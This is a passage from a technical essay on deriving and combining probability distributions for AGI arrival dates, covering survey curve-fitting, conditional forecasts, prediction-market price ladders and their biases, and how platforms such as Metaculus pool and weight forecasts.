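Three answers leave nearly all of F blank. AI Impacts fills it in with a gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times. Its density at t years from now is

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

where k sets the shape, θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. When k is 1, the yearly chance is constant. When k is larger, the chance starts near zero and builds up. For each respondent, a program searches for the k and θ that make the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible.

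The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually misses the three answers slightly. In the 2016 survey, the median answers for full automation of labor were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. If one respondent had given exactly those answers, a gamma curve with k = 4 and θ = 28 would come within three percentage points of all of them. A log-normal curve, on which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, would fit them exactly. So would a curve that follows the log-normal for 200 years and then stays flat at 90%, with the last 10% on "never".

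| | Gamma | Log-normal | Log-normal, then "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Within 100 years | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| Within 200 years | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| After 300 years, or never | 0.6% | 2.1% | 10% |
| After 400 years, or never | 0.04% | 0.5% | 10% |

We can't usefully choose between these curves from the respondent's answers, because nobody's beliefs about the year 2216 are accurate to three percentage points. Yet the probability left after 400 years differs by a factor of more than 250 between the first column and the last. Beyond the 90% point, the figures come from the choice of curve family.

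A gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view that the milestone may never happen. Zhang and colleagues advise readers to remember this when interpreting the distant tail, and suspect that it helps make their combined curve too steep.

With the fixed-year wording, even the median can depend on the formula used to fit the answers. Suppose the same respondent believes the log-normal curve and is asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Her answers would be practically zero, 0.1% and 4.5%, which she would probably round to 0%, 0% and 5%. Curves with very different medians fit those three numbers, and her real median, 100 years, is far beyond the last year in the question.

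Such extrapolation could widen the gap between the two wordings for remote milestones. It does not explain the 2023 gap for high-level machine intelligence well, because the fixed-year group's median of 34 years fell between two of the years that respondents had usually considered, although some individuals' medians would still have fallen beyond 50 years.

### Asking whether, then when

LEAP allows for the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) never arrives by asking for a probability and then a date. It first asks how likely it is that more than half of its panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asks in which year this will happen, if it does.

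Besides the cap of five times the human cost, the definition requires the system to be commercially available. In every primarily non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. A footnote in the institute's article describes the milestone more strictly, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. The detailed definition is the better one to use when comparing this forecast with others.

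The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance of majority agreement before 2100, but the superforecasters' conditional median was slightly earlier, 2047 rather than 2050. The condition is easy to miss in the institute's heading, which reads that experts expect AGI before 2100 "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

To remove the condition, let p be the probability of agreement before 2100 and G(t) the probability of agreement by year t if it comes before 2100. Then

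F(t) = p × G(t)

If p is 0.8, the unconditional distribution F reaches 0.5 where the conditional distribution G reaches 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The unconditional median is therefore the 62.5th percentile of G, which is later than G's own median. The 62.5th percentile is halfway between the 50th, published as 2050, and the 75th, published as 2065. Spreading the probability evenly over those years gives an unconditional median of about 2057.

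| Experts | If most panellists agree before 2100 | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 2039 | About 2042 |
| Median | 2050 | About 2057 |
| Upper quartile | 2065 | Between 2065 and 2100 |
| Chance by 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| Chance before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional upper quartile is the 93.75th percentile of the conditional distribution, and the published figures give no date between the 75th percentile and the end of the century. The median is also sensitive to p. It would be about 2053 if p were 90% and about 2063 if p were 70%.

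The remaining 20% includes more than the chance of no AGI this century. It also covers worlds where AGI exists but most panellists dispute it, perhaps because AI still can't do one difficult occupation, and any chance that the panel no longer exists to be asked. A majority could also agree that AGI exists before it does. The forecast is about a particular group's judgement, which may come some years after the technology.

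### Why multiplying medians is only approximate

The multiplication is exact for one person but may not be for a panel. It combines the panel's median answers to two questions, and the expert who gave the median answer to one may not have given the median answer to the other.

Three imaginary experts put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%. Their chances of agreement by 2050, given agreement before 2100, are 80%, 50% and 30%, but not necessarily in the same order. The medians are 80% and 50%, so multiplying them gives 40% regardless of which expert gave which conditional chance.

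| Conditional chance by 2050 from the expert who said 95%, 80%, 40% | Each expert's unconditional chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 50%, 30% | 76%, 40%, 12% | 40% |
| 50%, 80%, 30% | 47.5%, 64%, 12% | 47.5% |
| 30%, 80%, 50% | 28.5%, 64%, 20% | 28.5% |

The product is right in the top row, where the experts rank in the same order on both questions. Real panels probably resemble that row more than the others, because someone who expects fast progress is likely to think AGI is both more probable and nearer. So 40% by 2050 is a reasonable estimate, although hundreds of people won't rank in exactly the same order on both questions.

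The order of multiplying and taking the median matters more when experts disagree more, and LEAP's experts can disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30% or lower. The institute could avoid the approximation by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

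AI Impacts' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence are also conditional, though readers seldom treat them that way. In 2023, respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but the published results give no probability for that assumption. Readers therefore can't convert the median of 2047 to an unconditional one, as they can with LEAP's 2050. If there were a 10% chance of a disruption that ruled out the milestone altogether, and the yearly chance of reaching it were otherwise constant, the median would move from 2047 to about 2051.

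## Deriving a distribution from market prices

On Kalshi, people can bet on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI before 2027, before 2028 or before 2030. Each contract's price gives one point on F, the cumulative probability. The first two price columns below are from early 2026 listings on Octagon AI, a site that republishes Kalshi's prices.

| Deadline | Cost of "yes" | Cost of "no" | What a seller of "yes" gets | Midpoint |
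|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 16 cents | 85 cents | 15 cents | 15.5 |
| Before 2028 | 28 cents | 73 cents | 27 cents | 27.5 |
| Before 2030 | 48 cents | 57 cents | 43 cents | 45.5 |

A "yes" and a "no" on the same deadline together always pay one dollar, so someone selling "no" at 85 cents is in effect offering to buy "yes" at 15 cents. The gap between the buying and selling prices is the spread. Octagon AI gives implied probabilities of 16%, 28% and 48%, but those are the prices a buyer pays. The midpoint of the spread is a fairer estimate, and for the 2030 deadline it is 2.5 percentage points lower.

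Subtracting neighbouring midpoints gives a probability of 12% for 2027 and 18% for 2028 and 2029 together, an average of 9 points a year. The spreads add up when prices are subtracted, so the probability for 2028 and 2029 could be as low as 15% (43 − 28) or as high as 21% (48 − 27).

The remaining 54.5% covers 2030, every later year and "never". F doesn't reach one half by the last deadline, so the median can't be calculated from this ladder alone. If the yearly chance stays at about 13%, roughly its level in 2028 and 2029, the median falls in August 2030. If it drops to 2%, the median falls in the spring of 2034. Both assumptions are consistent with every price in the table.

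By April 2026 the three prices had fallen to 15, 26 and 44 cents, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, which also says that OpenAI's own announcement settles the contract. *Forecasting AGI*, an essay that discusses a similar market, notes that the company might announce AGI for publicity, so the price may overstate the chance that AGI is actually achieved.

### Finding a median between two deadlines

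A ladder with later deadlines can give a median. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* asks when customers will be able to use a system that scores above 95% on a ten-part test of human cognitive abilities. In December 2025 its prices were:

| Before the start of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 12% | 19% | 30% | 44% | 60% | 70% |

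F rises from 44% at the start of 2030 to 60% at the start of 2032, so it passes 50% between those dates. If the probability is spread evenly over the two years, the median is (50 − 44)/(60 − 44), or three eighths, of the way through, at the beginning of October 2030. The same calculation puts the lower quartile in July 2028. It gives no upper quartile, because 30% of the probability lies after the last deadline.

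The dates assume that "2030" means the start of 2030. The rules support that reading, since an answer pays only if its year comes after the release, but a trader could take the title's "by which years" to include all of 2030, which would move every date a year later.

Only 11 people had traded in this market, with a turnover of 8,736 units of Manifold's play money. *AGI When?*, which displays one expected year instead of a ladder, had about 1,100 traders and a turnover of 1.1 million. Real-money bets tend to be on nearer events. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million.

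Even in a busy market, the price can differ from what the typical trader believes. Suppose traders have equal budgets and each stakes everything on whichever side looks profitable. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) shows that supply then meets demand at the price p where a share p of the traders think the chance is higher than p. At 16 cents, only 16% of traders think the chance is above 16%, so the median belief is lower than the price. For a contract above 50 cents, the median belief is higher than the price. Cautious traders stake less when the odds are only slightly in their favour, which brings the price closer to the average belief.

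### When a later deadline costs less

F can't fall over time, but nothing stops the price of a later deadline from standing below that of an earlier one. Kalshi's ladder on whether any company will announce AGI shows this. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gives these prices for 28 March 2026:

| Announcement before | Price |
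|---|---|
| 1 April 2028 | 51% |
| 1 July 2028 | 48% |
| 1 January 2029 | 56% |
| 1 January 2030 | 57% |
| 1 January 2031 | 62% |

The July contract should cost at least as much as the April one. If these prices were really on offer, a trader could buy "yes" on July for 48 cents and "no" on April for 49 cents, a total of 97 cents.

| When the announcement comes | "Yes" on July pays | "No" on April pays | Total |
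|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2028 | $1 | Nothing | $1 |
| April to June 2028 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| July 2028 or later, or never | Nothing | $1 | $1 |

The trader gets back at least a dollar whatever happens. This risk-free profit is called arbitrage. The trades also correct the prices, because buying "yes" on July raises its price and buying "no" on April lowers April's "yes" price.

But 3 cents is a small margin. A 5-cent spread on each contract, like the one on the OpenAI contract for 2030, would raise the cost from 97 cents to 102. A fee of 1.5 cents per contract would also wipe out the guaranteed profit. Even with no spread or fee, the trader would have to wait up to two years to earn 3 cents on 97, about 1.5% a year, plus a small chance of the extra dollar. The listed prices may also come from trades on different days, in which case the trader could never have bought both contracts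 for 97 cents.

A reader who only wants a distribution can treat such a pair as one noisy measurement. Averaging 51 and 48 gives 49.5% for both dates and puts the median in the middle of July 2028. Using the April price unadjusted would put the median before April. The difference of a few months is well within the error of such prices.

The later prices are in the right order but still look odd, because they imply that F rises 6.5 points in the second half of 2028, 1 point in all of 2029 and 5 points in 2030. It's hard to see why companies would stop making announcements for a year. More likely, hardly anyone had traded the 2029 and 2030 deadlines against each other. Merging the periods gives a steadier figure of 12.5 points over the two and a half years from July 2028, or 5 points a year.

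Manifold has the same problem when users enter dates as separate answers. A trader who often writes such questions complained that "Before 2026" can end up with a higher probability than "Before 2027" when few people bet. He proposed passing part of each bet on to the neighbouring date. If three successive deadlines stood at 20%, 25% and 30%, a bet big enough to push the middle one to 35% would instead leave them at 20%, 32% and 32%. He set up a market on when Manifold would build something like this, and every deadline up to the first quarter of 2025 resolved as "no".

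Some Manifold ladders are spread across several pages. *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, for example, links to separate markets with the same criteria but different years. Traders can correct a mismatch between these markets only if they notice it and have enough play money.

### What locked-up money does to the price

A trader who buys a contract on a distant deadline can't use that money for anything else until she sells or the contract settles. Page and Clemen's model shows how this affects prices. Let β be what a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to by the deadline, p the price of "yes" and q the trader's probability. Buying "yes" beats the other investment only if q is greater than pβ, and buying "no" only if 1 − q is greater than (1 − p)β. If all the traders agree on q, nobody wants to trade while

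q/β ≤ p ≤ 1 − (1 − q)/β

If the deadline is three years away and money can earn 4% a year elsewhere, β is 1.04³, or about 1.125. If the true chance is 1%, "no" is worth buying only below 0.99/1.125, or 88 cents, which is when "yes" is above 12 cents. If the true chance is 50%, the price of "yes" can stay anywhere from about 44 to 56 cents without making either side worth buying.

The band is always 1 − 1/β wide, which is 11 cents here. That is tolerable around 50 cents but too wide for a small tail probability, because a reader could mistake a 1% chance for a 12% chance. The top of the band also falls as the deadline approaches, from 12.0 cents with three years left to 8.5 with two and 4.8 with one, so a price could fall from 12 cents to 5 even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

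A fee of 1 cent per contract widens the band to about 43 to 57 cents when the chance is 50%. When the chance is 1%, "no" is worth buying only once "yes" is above 13 cents, and "yes" isn't worth buying at any price. A spread between buyers' and sellers' prices also widens the band. If buyers offer 1 cent for a contract and sellers want 3, the quotes alone are compatible with probabilities that differ threefold.

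These bands show how far a price can stray before traders would correct it, and prices need not sit at the edges. The model also assumes that everyone holds until the deadline. In practice, someone who buys "no" at 88 cents can sell at 95 if others come to share her view next month. "Yes" can also pay out early, so its buyers may wait less than three years.

### Interest on positions

An exchange can narrow the band by paying interest on the contracts people hold. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024, at 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions. Its help page now lists a variable rate of 3.50%. Customers qualify if they are in the United States or its territories and keep an average monthly balance of at least $250. Kalshi calculates the interest on the latest traded prices, not on what the customer paid.

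The next table assumes a deadline three years away and a price that barely moves in the meantime. The 10% rows are for a trader who would otherwise buy stocks and expects a return near the long-run US average, ignoring the risk.

| Return available elsewhere | Interest on the position | "Yes" price above which "no" pays, if the chance is 1% | Where the price can rest, if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
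| 4% | None | 12 cents | 44 to 56 cents |
| 4% | 3.5% | 2.6 cents | 49 to 51 cents |
| 10% | None | 26 cents | 38 to 62 cents |
| 10% | 3.5% | 19 cents | 41 to 59 cents |

The interest Kalshi pays removes most of the problem for someone who would otherwise keep the money in a savings account, but much less of it for someone who would otherwise buy shares.

Polymarket pays 4% a year, but only on selected markets. In March 2026 its list had 13 events, all about elections, national leaders or a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, so an AI contract there would still have had the full 11-cent band.

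Manifold's traders bet play money, so they give up no interest, but they can't use the same money for other bets. Page and Clemen make this argument about skilled traders on ordinary exchanges. Someone who expects to make 2% on each trade would earn over 10% from five trades in a row, but can't make those trades with money tied up in a contract that settles far in the future. The traders best able to correct a wrong price may therefore forgo the most profit by holding such a contract.

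### Evidence that long-dated prices are biased

Page and Clemen tested their model on more than 500,000 transactions from 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. They left out markets that lasted less than about a month and compared prices with how often the events happened.

| Price | How often the event happened, all markets | Political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
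| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

Prices were too close to 50 cents, especially more than 100 days before expiry. Unlikely outcomes were therefore too expensive and likely ones too cheap, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias.

On a ladder, this kind of bias would make F too high at early deadlines, where the true chance is small, and too low at late ones. The distribution would be too wide, with the lower quartile too early and the upper quartile too late. The median would shift least because the price there is near 50 cents.

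Page and Clemen tested whether the bias was large enough to profit from. In the later half of their data, buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below returned 9.55% on average. A trader who discounted future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing. That rate is high for an investor, but perhaps not for a gambler who wants to keep playing.

Their model is less accurate at extreme prices. It predicts that nobody would trade a one-year contract above about 95 cents or below about 5 cents if they could earn 5% elsewhere. People on Intrade did, and the prices closest to zero and one dollar were fairly accurate. Page and Clemen suspect that the traders who remained enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. The 12-cent figure for a 1% chance therefore illustrates how far a price can be from the probability, but it isn't a reliable correction for every low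 price.

The Intrade data also don't extend as far ahead as the deadlines on an AI ladder. The longest market lasted 649 days. Markets on topics other than sports and politics lasted 42 days on average and 107 at most, so they provide almost no evidence about distant questions on technology.

Maresca (2026) explains in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that interest on positions is too recent for a similar test, because no contract with a horizon much over a year had both opened and settled under the new rules. Maresca instead simulated a market with ten traders per session, all instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instructed to take high or medium risks. The event's true probability was 5% or 95%, and each trader saw 200 random draws as evidence of it. The traders traded for ten rounds and could put the rest of their money into a safe or a risky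 asset. The event was four days away in some sessions and two years away in others.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, 4% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Final spread | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The long wait added only 0.7 points to the error, compared with about 6 points in a theoretical model that Maresca adapted to the same set-up. It had a much larger effect on how much the traders were willing to commit. Paying interest reversed most of both effects but left the spread nearly as wide. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the bias, partly because distant events are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to interest.

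That conclusion may be too optimistic. Maresca dropped cautious traders from the experiment after pilot runs because they rarely bought contracts, but these are the traders a long wait deters most. The simulated traders also had a clear statistical signal about the true probability, which nobody has for AGI. The result on participation is more plausible, and it fits the OpenAI ladder, where the spread was 1 cent on the two nearer deadlines and 5 cents on the last.

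### Markets that price every date

A ladder's gaps and order violations both come from selling each deadline separately. A market can instead divide the calendar into periods that don't overlap, sell a contract on each, and keep the prices adding up to one dollar. F at the end of any period is then the sum of the prices up to that point, so it can't decrease from one date to a later one.

*The Gates Hillman prediction market* (Othman and Sandholm, 2013) describes the best-known example, a market that predicted the opening day of a pair of buildings at Carnegie Mellon University. The market covered 365 possible opening days, about ten times as many outcomes as any earlier prediction market had offered. With so many contracts, someone betting on 14 August might wait weeks for anyone to take the other side. The market solved this problem with an automated market maker, a program that always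 quotes a price and trades with anyone.

The program used the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. If traders hold qᵢ contracts on day i, its price is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(q₃₆₅/b))

where b is a number that the organiser chooses in advance. Buying a day's contract raises its price and lowers all the others in proportion. A trader who moves the prices and holds on until the building opens makes a profit of

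b × (ln(new price of the actual day) − ln(old price of that day))

This rule pays a trader according to how much their forecast improves on the previous forecast's log score, and a trader whose forecast scores worse loses money by the same formula.

The organiser covers the program's losses. If all 365 days start at the same price, the program can lose at most b × ln 365, or about 5.9b. With b set at $100, that is $590.

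The market exposed two faults in the rule. First, prices formed spikes on single days, because the formula doesn't account for which days are next to each other. With b at $100 and all days starting at the same price, a bet of $4.86 raises one day from 0.27% to 5%, which makes it 19 times as likely as the day before or after. Hardly anyone believes that a building is 19 times as likely to open on a Tuesday as on the Wednesday. Othman and Sandholm also complained that a bet of a given size moves prices just as far after thousands of trades as on the first day. If b is too small, even modest bets make late prices jump, and if it is too large, early traders can barely move prices and the organiser risks a bigger loss.

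The market still produced a usable, detailed forecast. Othman and Sandholm, who could link each trade to a trader, found that prices anticipated official announcements about the opening day and also reacted to them.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation such markets need and make their prices more consistent. *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2010) gives a general way to offer a smaller set of contracts, and still price them sensibly, when there are too many outcomes for a program to track a contract for each. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) presents a market maker that removes arbitrage between logically linked contracts. This can be extremely hard in general, but for a series of deadlines the only rule is that a contract for a later deadline must cost at least as much as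 one for an earlier deadline, which a program can check quickly. Other designs let people bet on any interval of dates, such as March to October 2031, without the organiser choosing the dates beforehand.

For an AI milestone, quarterly contracts would be enough, rather than daily ones. Quarters from 2027 to the end of 2050, plus one contract for "later or never", make 97 outcomes. If all started at the same price, the organiser could lose at most about 4.6b, or $46,000 if b is $10,000. Spikes would matter less, since a reader can add the prices of four quarters together. But money would still be locked up under this formula. Someone who buys "later or never" has to wait until 2051 to be paid, so that contract is likely to be too cheap unless the market pays interest.

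### What a price adds, and what it leaves out

Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can profit from trades that correct it, without having to persuade other forecasters or build a reputation. Someone who buys the 2030 contract at 48 cents can sell it at 60 as soon as news raises the price, whereas a forecaster on Metaculus has to wait for the question to resolve. A wide spread between the buying and selling prices is a sign that few people are willing to trade near the quoted price.

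Contributors to a pooled forecast don't stake money, so they can state a 1% chance for 2100 without locking up 99 cents for decades. The forecast also covers the years between and beyond the market's deadlines, and it keeps each person's answer. A market price of 48 cents could come from a thousand people who all think the chance is about even, or from two camps who think it is 10% and 90%. A reader can't tell which from the price alone.

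Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, compared the two methods using the same people. Participants traded on geopolitical events and had to state their own probability, from 0 to 100, before each trade. When pooled using methods that had worked in earlier studies, these stated probabilities were at least as accurate as the market's prices, and combining them with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. The traders evidently had information that was not reflected in the prices. An exchange with an AI ladder could also collect that information by asking for a probability each time someone places an order.

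## Combining many forecasters' distributions

A survey or forecasting site collects hundreds of distributions and publishes one combined distribution. It can average the probabilities that forecasters give for each date, or average the dates they give for each probability. The two methods can produce medians several years apart from the same answers.

Suppose forecaster A has a median of 1 January 2028 and an interquartile range of 2 years, while forecaster B has a median of 1 January 2040 and an interquartile range of 6 years. Both use logistic curves. The odds of the milestone having happened triple every year on A's curve and every three years on B's.

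To average probabilities, pick a date and read both curves there. By 2030, A gives a 90% chance and B gives 2.5%, so the pooled chance is 46%. If A(t) and B(t) are their cumulative distributions,

F(t) = (A(t) + B(t)) / 2

To average dates, pick a probability instead. A reaches 25% in 2027 and B reaches it in 2037, so the pooled lower quartile is 2032. If A⁻¹(p) is the date at which A's curve reaches probability p,

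F⁻¹(p) = (A⁻¹(p) + B⁻¹(p)) / 2

| | A | B | Averaging dates | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 2027 | 2037 | 2032 | 2028 |
| Median | 2028 | 2040 | 2034 | 2031 |
| Upper quartile | 2029 | 2043 | 2036 | 2040 |
| Chance by 2030 | 90% | 2.5% | 10% | 46% |
| Chance between 2032 and 2036 | 1% | 14% | 50% | 7% |
| Chance after 2045 | Practically zero | 14% | 0.2% | 7% |

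The median in the last column is 2031 because A's and B's probabilities average 50% by then. A's odds are 27 to 1 in favour and B's are 27 to 1 against, so their probabilities add up to 100%.

### What each average claims

Averaging probabilities amounts to giving A and B an equal chance of being the one that is right. The resulting distribution has two peaks. Its density is about 14 percentage points a year at the start of 2028, falls to 1.4 in late 2032 and rises again to 4.6 around 2040. The median lies in the low-density stretch between the peaks, where the calendar year 2031 has only about a 2% chance. A reader who took the median for the most likely year would choose a year that neither forecaster expects.

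Averaging dates gives a single peak in the middle, with a 50% chance on the four years from 2032 to 2036, to which A gives 1% and B gives 14%. That is reasonable if the two are reading the same evidence and erring in opposite directions, for example by extending the same trend from different starting points. It makes little sense if A thinks current methods will be enough and B thinks the milestone needs a new idea, because there is then no particular reason to expect the true date to fall halfway between their forecasts.

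A third method, popular for yes/no questions, averages the logarithms of the odds. For two experts who say 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2%, whereas the plain average is 5.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average when you don't know which expert to trust. A and B show why. B puts half her probability after 2040, but averaging their log odds at every date leaves only 0.1% there and puts the quartiles in mid-2029 and mid-2032. This happens because A's steeper curve produces more extreme odds, which dominate the average.

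### What the tests have found

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, argued for averaging quantiles, which here are dates. They showed that both methods give the same mean, 2034 in the example, and that averaging quantiles gives a narrower distribution. On forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, averaged quantiles did better than averaged probabilities, both when the averaged probabilities were overconfident and when they were underconfident.

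In theory, averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasters who have different evidence produces a distribution that is too wide. Suppose several such forecasters each give an event a 70% chance. Each is unsure partly because she lacks evidence that the others have. Together their evidence may justify 85%, but the average is still 70%. Averaging whole distributions has the same effect.

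Forecasters often aren't well calibrated. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, used 49 studies in which 530 experts had also answered 580 questions from their own fields with known answers. For each expert and each pooled forecast, he tested whether the true values fell between the stated percentiles as often as they should. Only 140 of the 530 experts passed at the usual 5% level. Averaged probabilities failed in 2 of the 49 studies and averaged quantiles failed in 28, mostly because the ranges were too narrow.

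Averaging the experts' medians also gave worse point forecasts. Cooke found that the typical relative error (a geometric mean) was 63% with this method, compared with 43% for the median of the experts' averaged probabilities. When most people's ranges are too narrow, averaging their probabilities partly corrects for this by producing a wider combined range.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, list two studies of electricity prices that favour averaging probabilities and one that favours averaging quantiles. For wave heights up to a day ahead, the methods were about equally accurate.

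Taylor and Meng propose a compromise between averaging probabilities, which works vertically on a chart of cumulative distributions, and averaging dates, which works horizontally. They draw a sloping line across the chart, average the points where it meets each forecaster's curve, and repeat this for parallel lines. They choose the angle that would have scored best on past data. They tested the method on US deaths from COVID-19, which supply a new outcome every week, but nobody has a comparable run of AI milestones from which to estimate an angle.

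Averaging probabilities seems the safer default for AI dates. Professional economic forecasters repeatedly predict the same few quantities and soon learn how accurate they were. People who forecast an AI milestone in the 2040s are more like Cooke's experts, and they often disagree about how the milestone will be reached, which makes a date between their forecasts hard to defend.

Averaging dates is still better for interpolation. In Cooke's example, an expert has judged how far a pollutant spreads sideways at 10 km and at 20 km downwind, and somebody needs a figure for 15 km. Averaging the probabilities can make the spread at 15 km more uncertain than at 20 km, which is absurd. Similarly, if one person has given dates for AI that can do 50% and 90% of human tasks, the average of her dates is a sensible first guess for 70%.

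### Personal uncertainty and disagreement

When a pool averages probabilities, its width comes from two sources. People are unsure of their own forecasts, and their forecasts differ from one another. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, separates the two exactly:

variance of the pool = average of the personal variances + variance of the personal means

A logistic curve has a variance of π²s²/3, which is 2.7 square years for A and 24.5 for B, an average of 13.6. Their means are each 6 years from 2034, which adds 36. Disagreement between A and B therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the total variance of 49.6 square years.

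Averaging dates leaves disagreement between forecasters out of the pooled forecast's spread. If B moved her whole curve 60 years later, to a median of 2100, the two forecasters' medians would be 72 years apart. The averaged median would move to 2064, but the interquartile range would still be 4 years.

Readers can't tell from the published quartiles of an averaged-probability pool whether its width came from disagreement between forecasters or from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Two other people who gave identical distributions, with quartiles of 2028, 2031 and 2040, would have a pool with the same quartiles as A and B's. If their shared distribution is logistic on each side of the median, it puts 2.8% of its probability after 2060, more than 80 times as much as A and B's pool.

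The two pools also respond differently when the mix of participants changes. In a crowd where 55% of people hold A's view and 45% hold B's, the median is about the end of 2029. If the shares are reversed, it is late 2033. A platform that attracted a few more sceptics could therefore report a median nearly four years later even if nobody changed their mind. In the crowd where everyone agrees, adding more people with the same view would not change the median.

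Some organisations take medians across people instead of averages. If a third forecaster with a median of 2034 and an interquartile range of 4 years joins A and B, the median of the three curves is nearly the same as hers, so the pooled quartiles are 2032 and 2036. Averaging the three people's probabilities would put the quartiles in September 2028 and March 2038. Taylor and Meng note that a median curve is the same whether one takes the median of the probabilities at each date or of the dates at each probability, so there is no need to choose between vertical and horizontal pooling. However, the people at either end have little influence on the width of the pooled distribution.

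The Forecasting Research Institute's quartiles for AGI, 2039 and 2065, are medians of its experts' answers, so the 26 years between them roughly reflect how unsure a typical expert is. AI Impacts averages people's curves, so its distribution also reflects how much they disagree. It could be much wider than the Institute's even if both surveys had collected the same set of answers.

An organisation could show both kinds of spread by also publishing the quartiles of people's individual medians and the typical width of a person's own interquartile range. For A and B, that width would be 4 years, so a reader could see that the pooled range of 12 years came mostly from disagreement between them.

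### How Metaculus forms the community prediction

Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person, ranks these from oldest to newest and gives the newer ones more weight. An older description of the calculation gives the weights as

w(n) ∝ e^√n

where n is 1 for the oldest forecast. The weight rises steeply with rank on a busy question. If 1,674 people had forecasts standing on the weakly general AI question, the newest 55 would hold about half the total weight, and the oldest 837 would share less than a thousandth of one percent. Somebody who had just updated would count for about 21 times as much as under equal weights.

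Metaculus describes the result in general as a median of these weighted forecasts. That is clear enough for a yes/no question, where each forecast is a single number. But each forecast on a date question is a curve, and the current FAQ doesn't specify whether the site takes the median of the curves at each date or averages them.

Metaculus probably averages its forecasters' distributions rather than taking their median. According to the older description, it combines the weighted forecasts into one distribution function, and the FAQ's passage on grouped questions distinguishes a median from a "weighted aggregate". The 2.3% probability after 2200 on the weakly general AI question also suggests averaging. For a median to produce that figure, forecasters holding at least half the weight would have had to put 2.3% or more beyond 2200, which takes a deliberate effort with the sliders. An average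 could produce it if only a few percent of the weight belonged to people who thought the milestone would probably never come. If Metaculus does average, the quartiles on its date questions reflect disagreement between forecasters as well as each forecaster's own uncertainty.

A forecast's weight depends on its rank by recency, not its age. A three-year-old forecast has almost no effect on a question that attracts new forecasts every day, but on a quiet question it may be among the newest and keep nearly all its influence. Stale forecasts are therefore a weaker explanation than they first seem for why the weakly general AI question still had probability on past dates, unless very few people had updated that year.

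On questions with few forecasts, by contrast, one newcomer can move the result. The question about multiple-choice tests has 90 forecasts, and the newest gets nearly 6% of the weight. If Metaculus averages the curves, a single new forecast that puts nearly all its probability after 2039 could account for the question's whole five-percentage-point rise in probability after that year.

Metaculus now withdraws old forecasts automatically. By default, a forecast lapses once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed since the forecaster last entered or reaffirmed it. Metaculus emails forecasters a reminder beforehand, and they can change the percentage in their settings. After a withdrawal, the forecaster doesn't affect the community prediction or earn a score until they forecast again. The default removes forecasts after a year on a ten-year question, but would take 18 years on one that runs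 from 2020 to 2200. Old forecasts therefore stay longest on the questions where people are most likely to forget them.

Reaffirming means entering the same forecast again, which presumably moves it back to the top of the ranking. Someone who does this every week without much thought would then get more weight than someone who spends a month on a forecast and leaves it alone for a year. Recency is a reasonable proxy for knowing the latest news, but that news may not deserve so much weight on a question about the 2040s.

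The same arithmetic is a good reason to leave out bots, as Metaculus does by default. A program can easily update every hour. On the weakly general AI question, a few dozen programs doing this could hold about half the weight for as long as they kept running. Metaculus labels aggregates that include bots "Include Bots".

### Weighting people by their record

Weighting by recency ignores how good a forecaster is. Until November 2024, Metaculus also calculated the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with better records and adjusted for their past errors. It extremised the result by pushing probabilities towards 0 or 1, to counter the underconfidence that averaging can cause. Visitors can now see the Metaculus Prediction only in the Aggregation Explorer tool.

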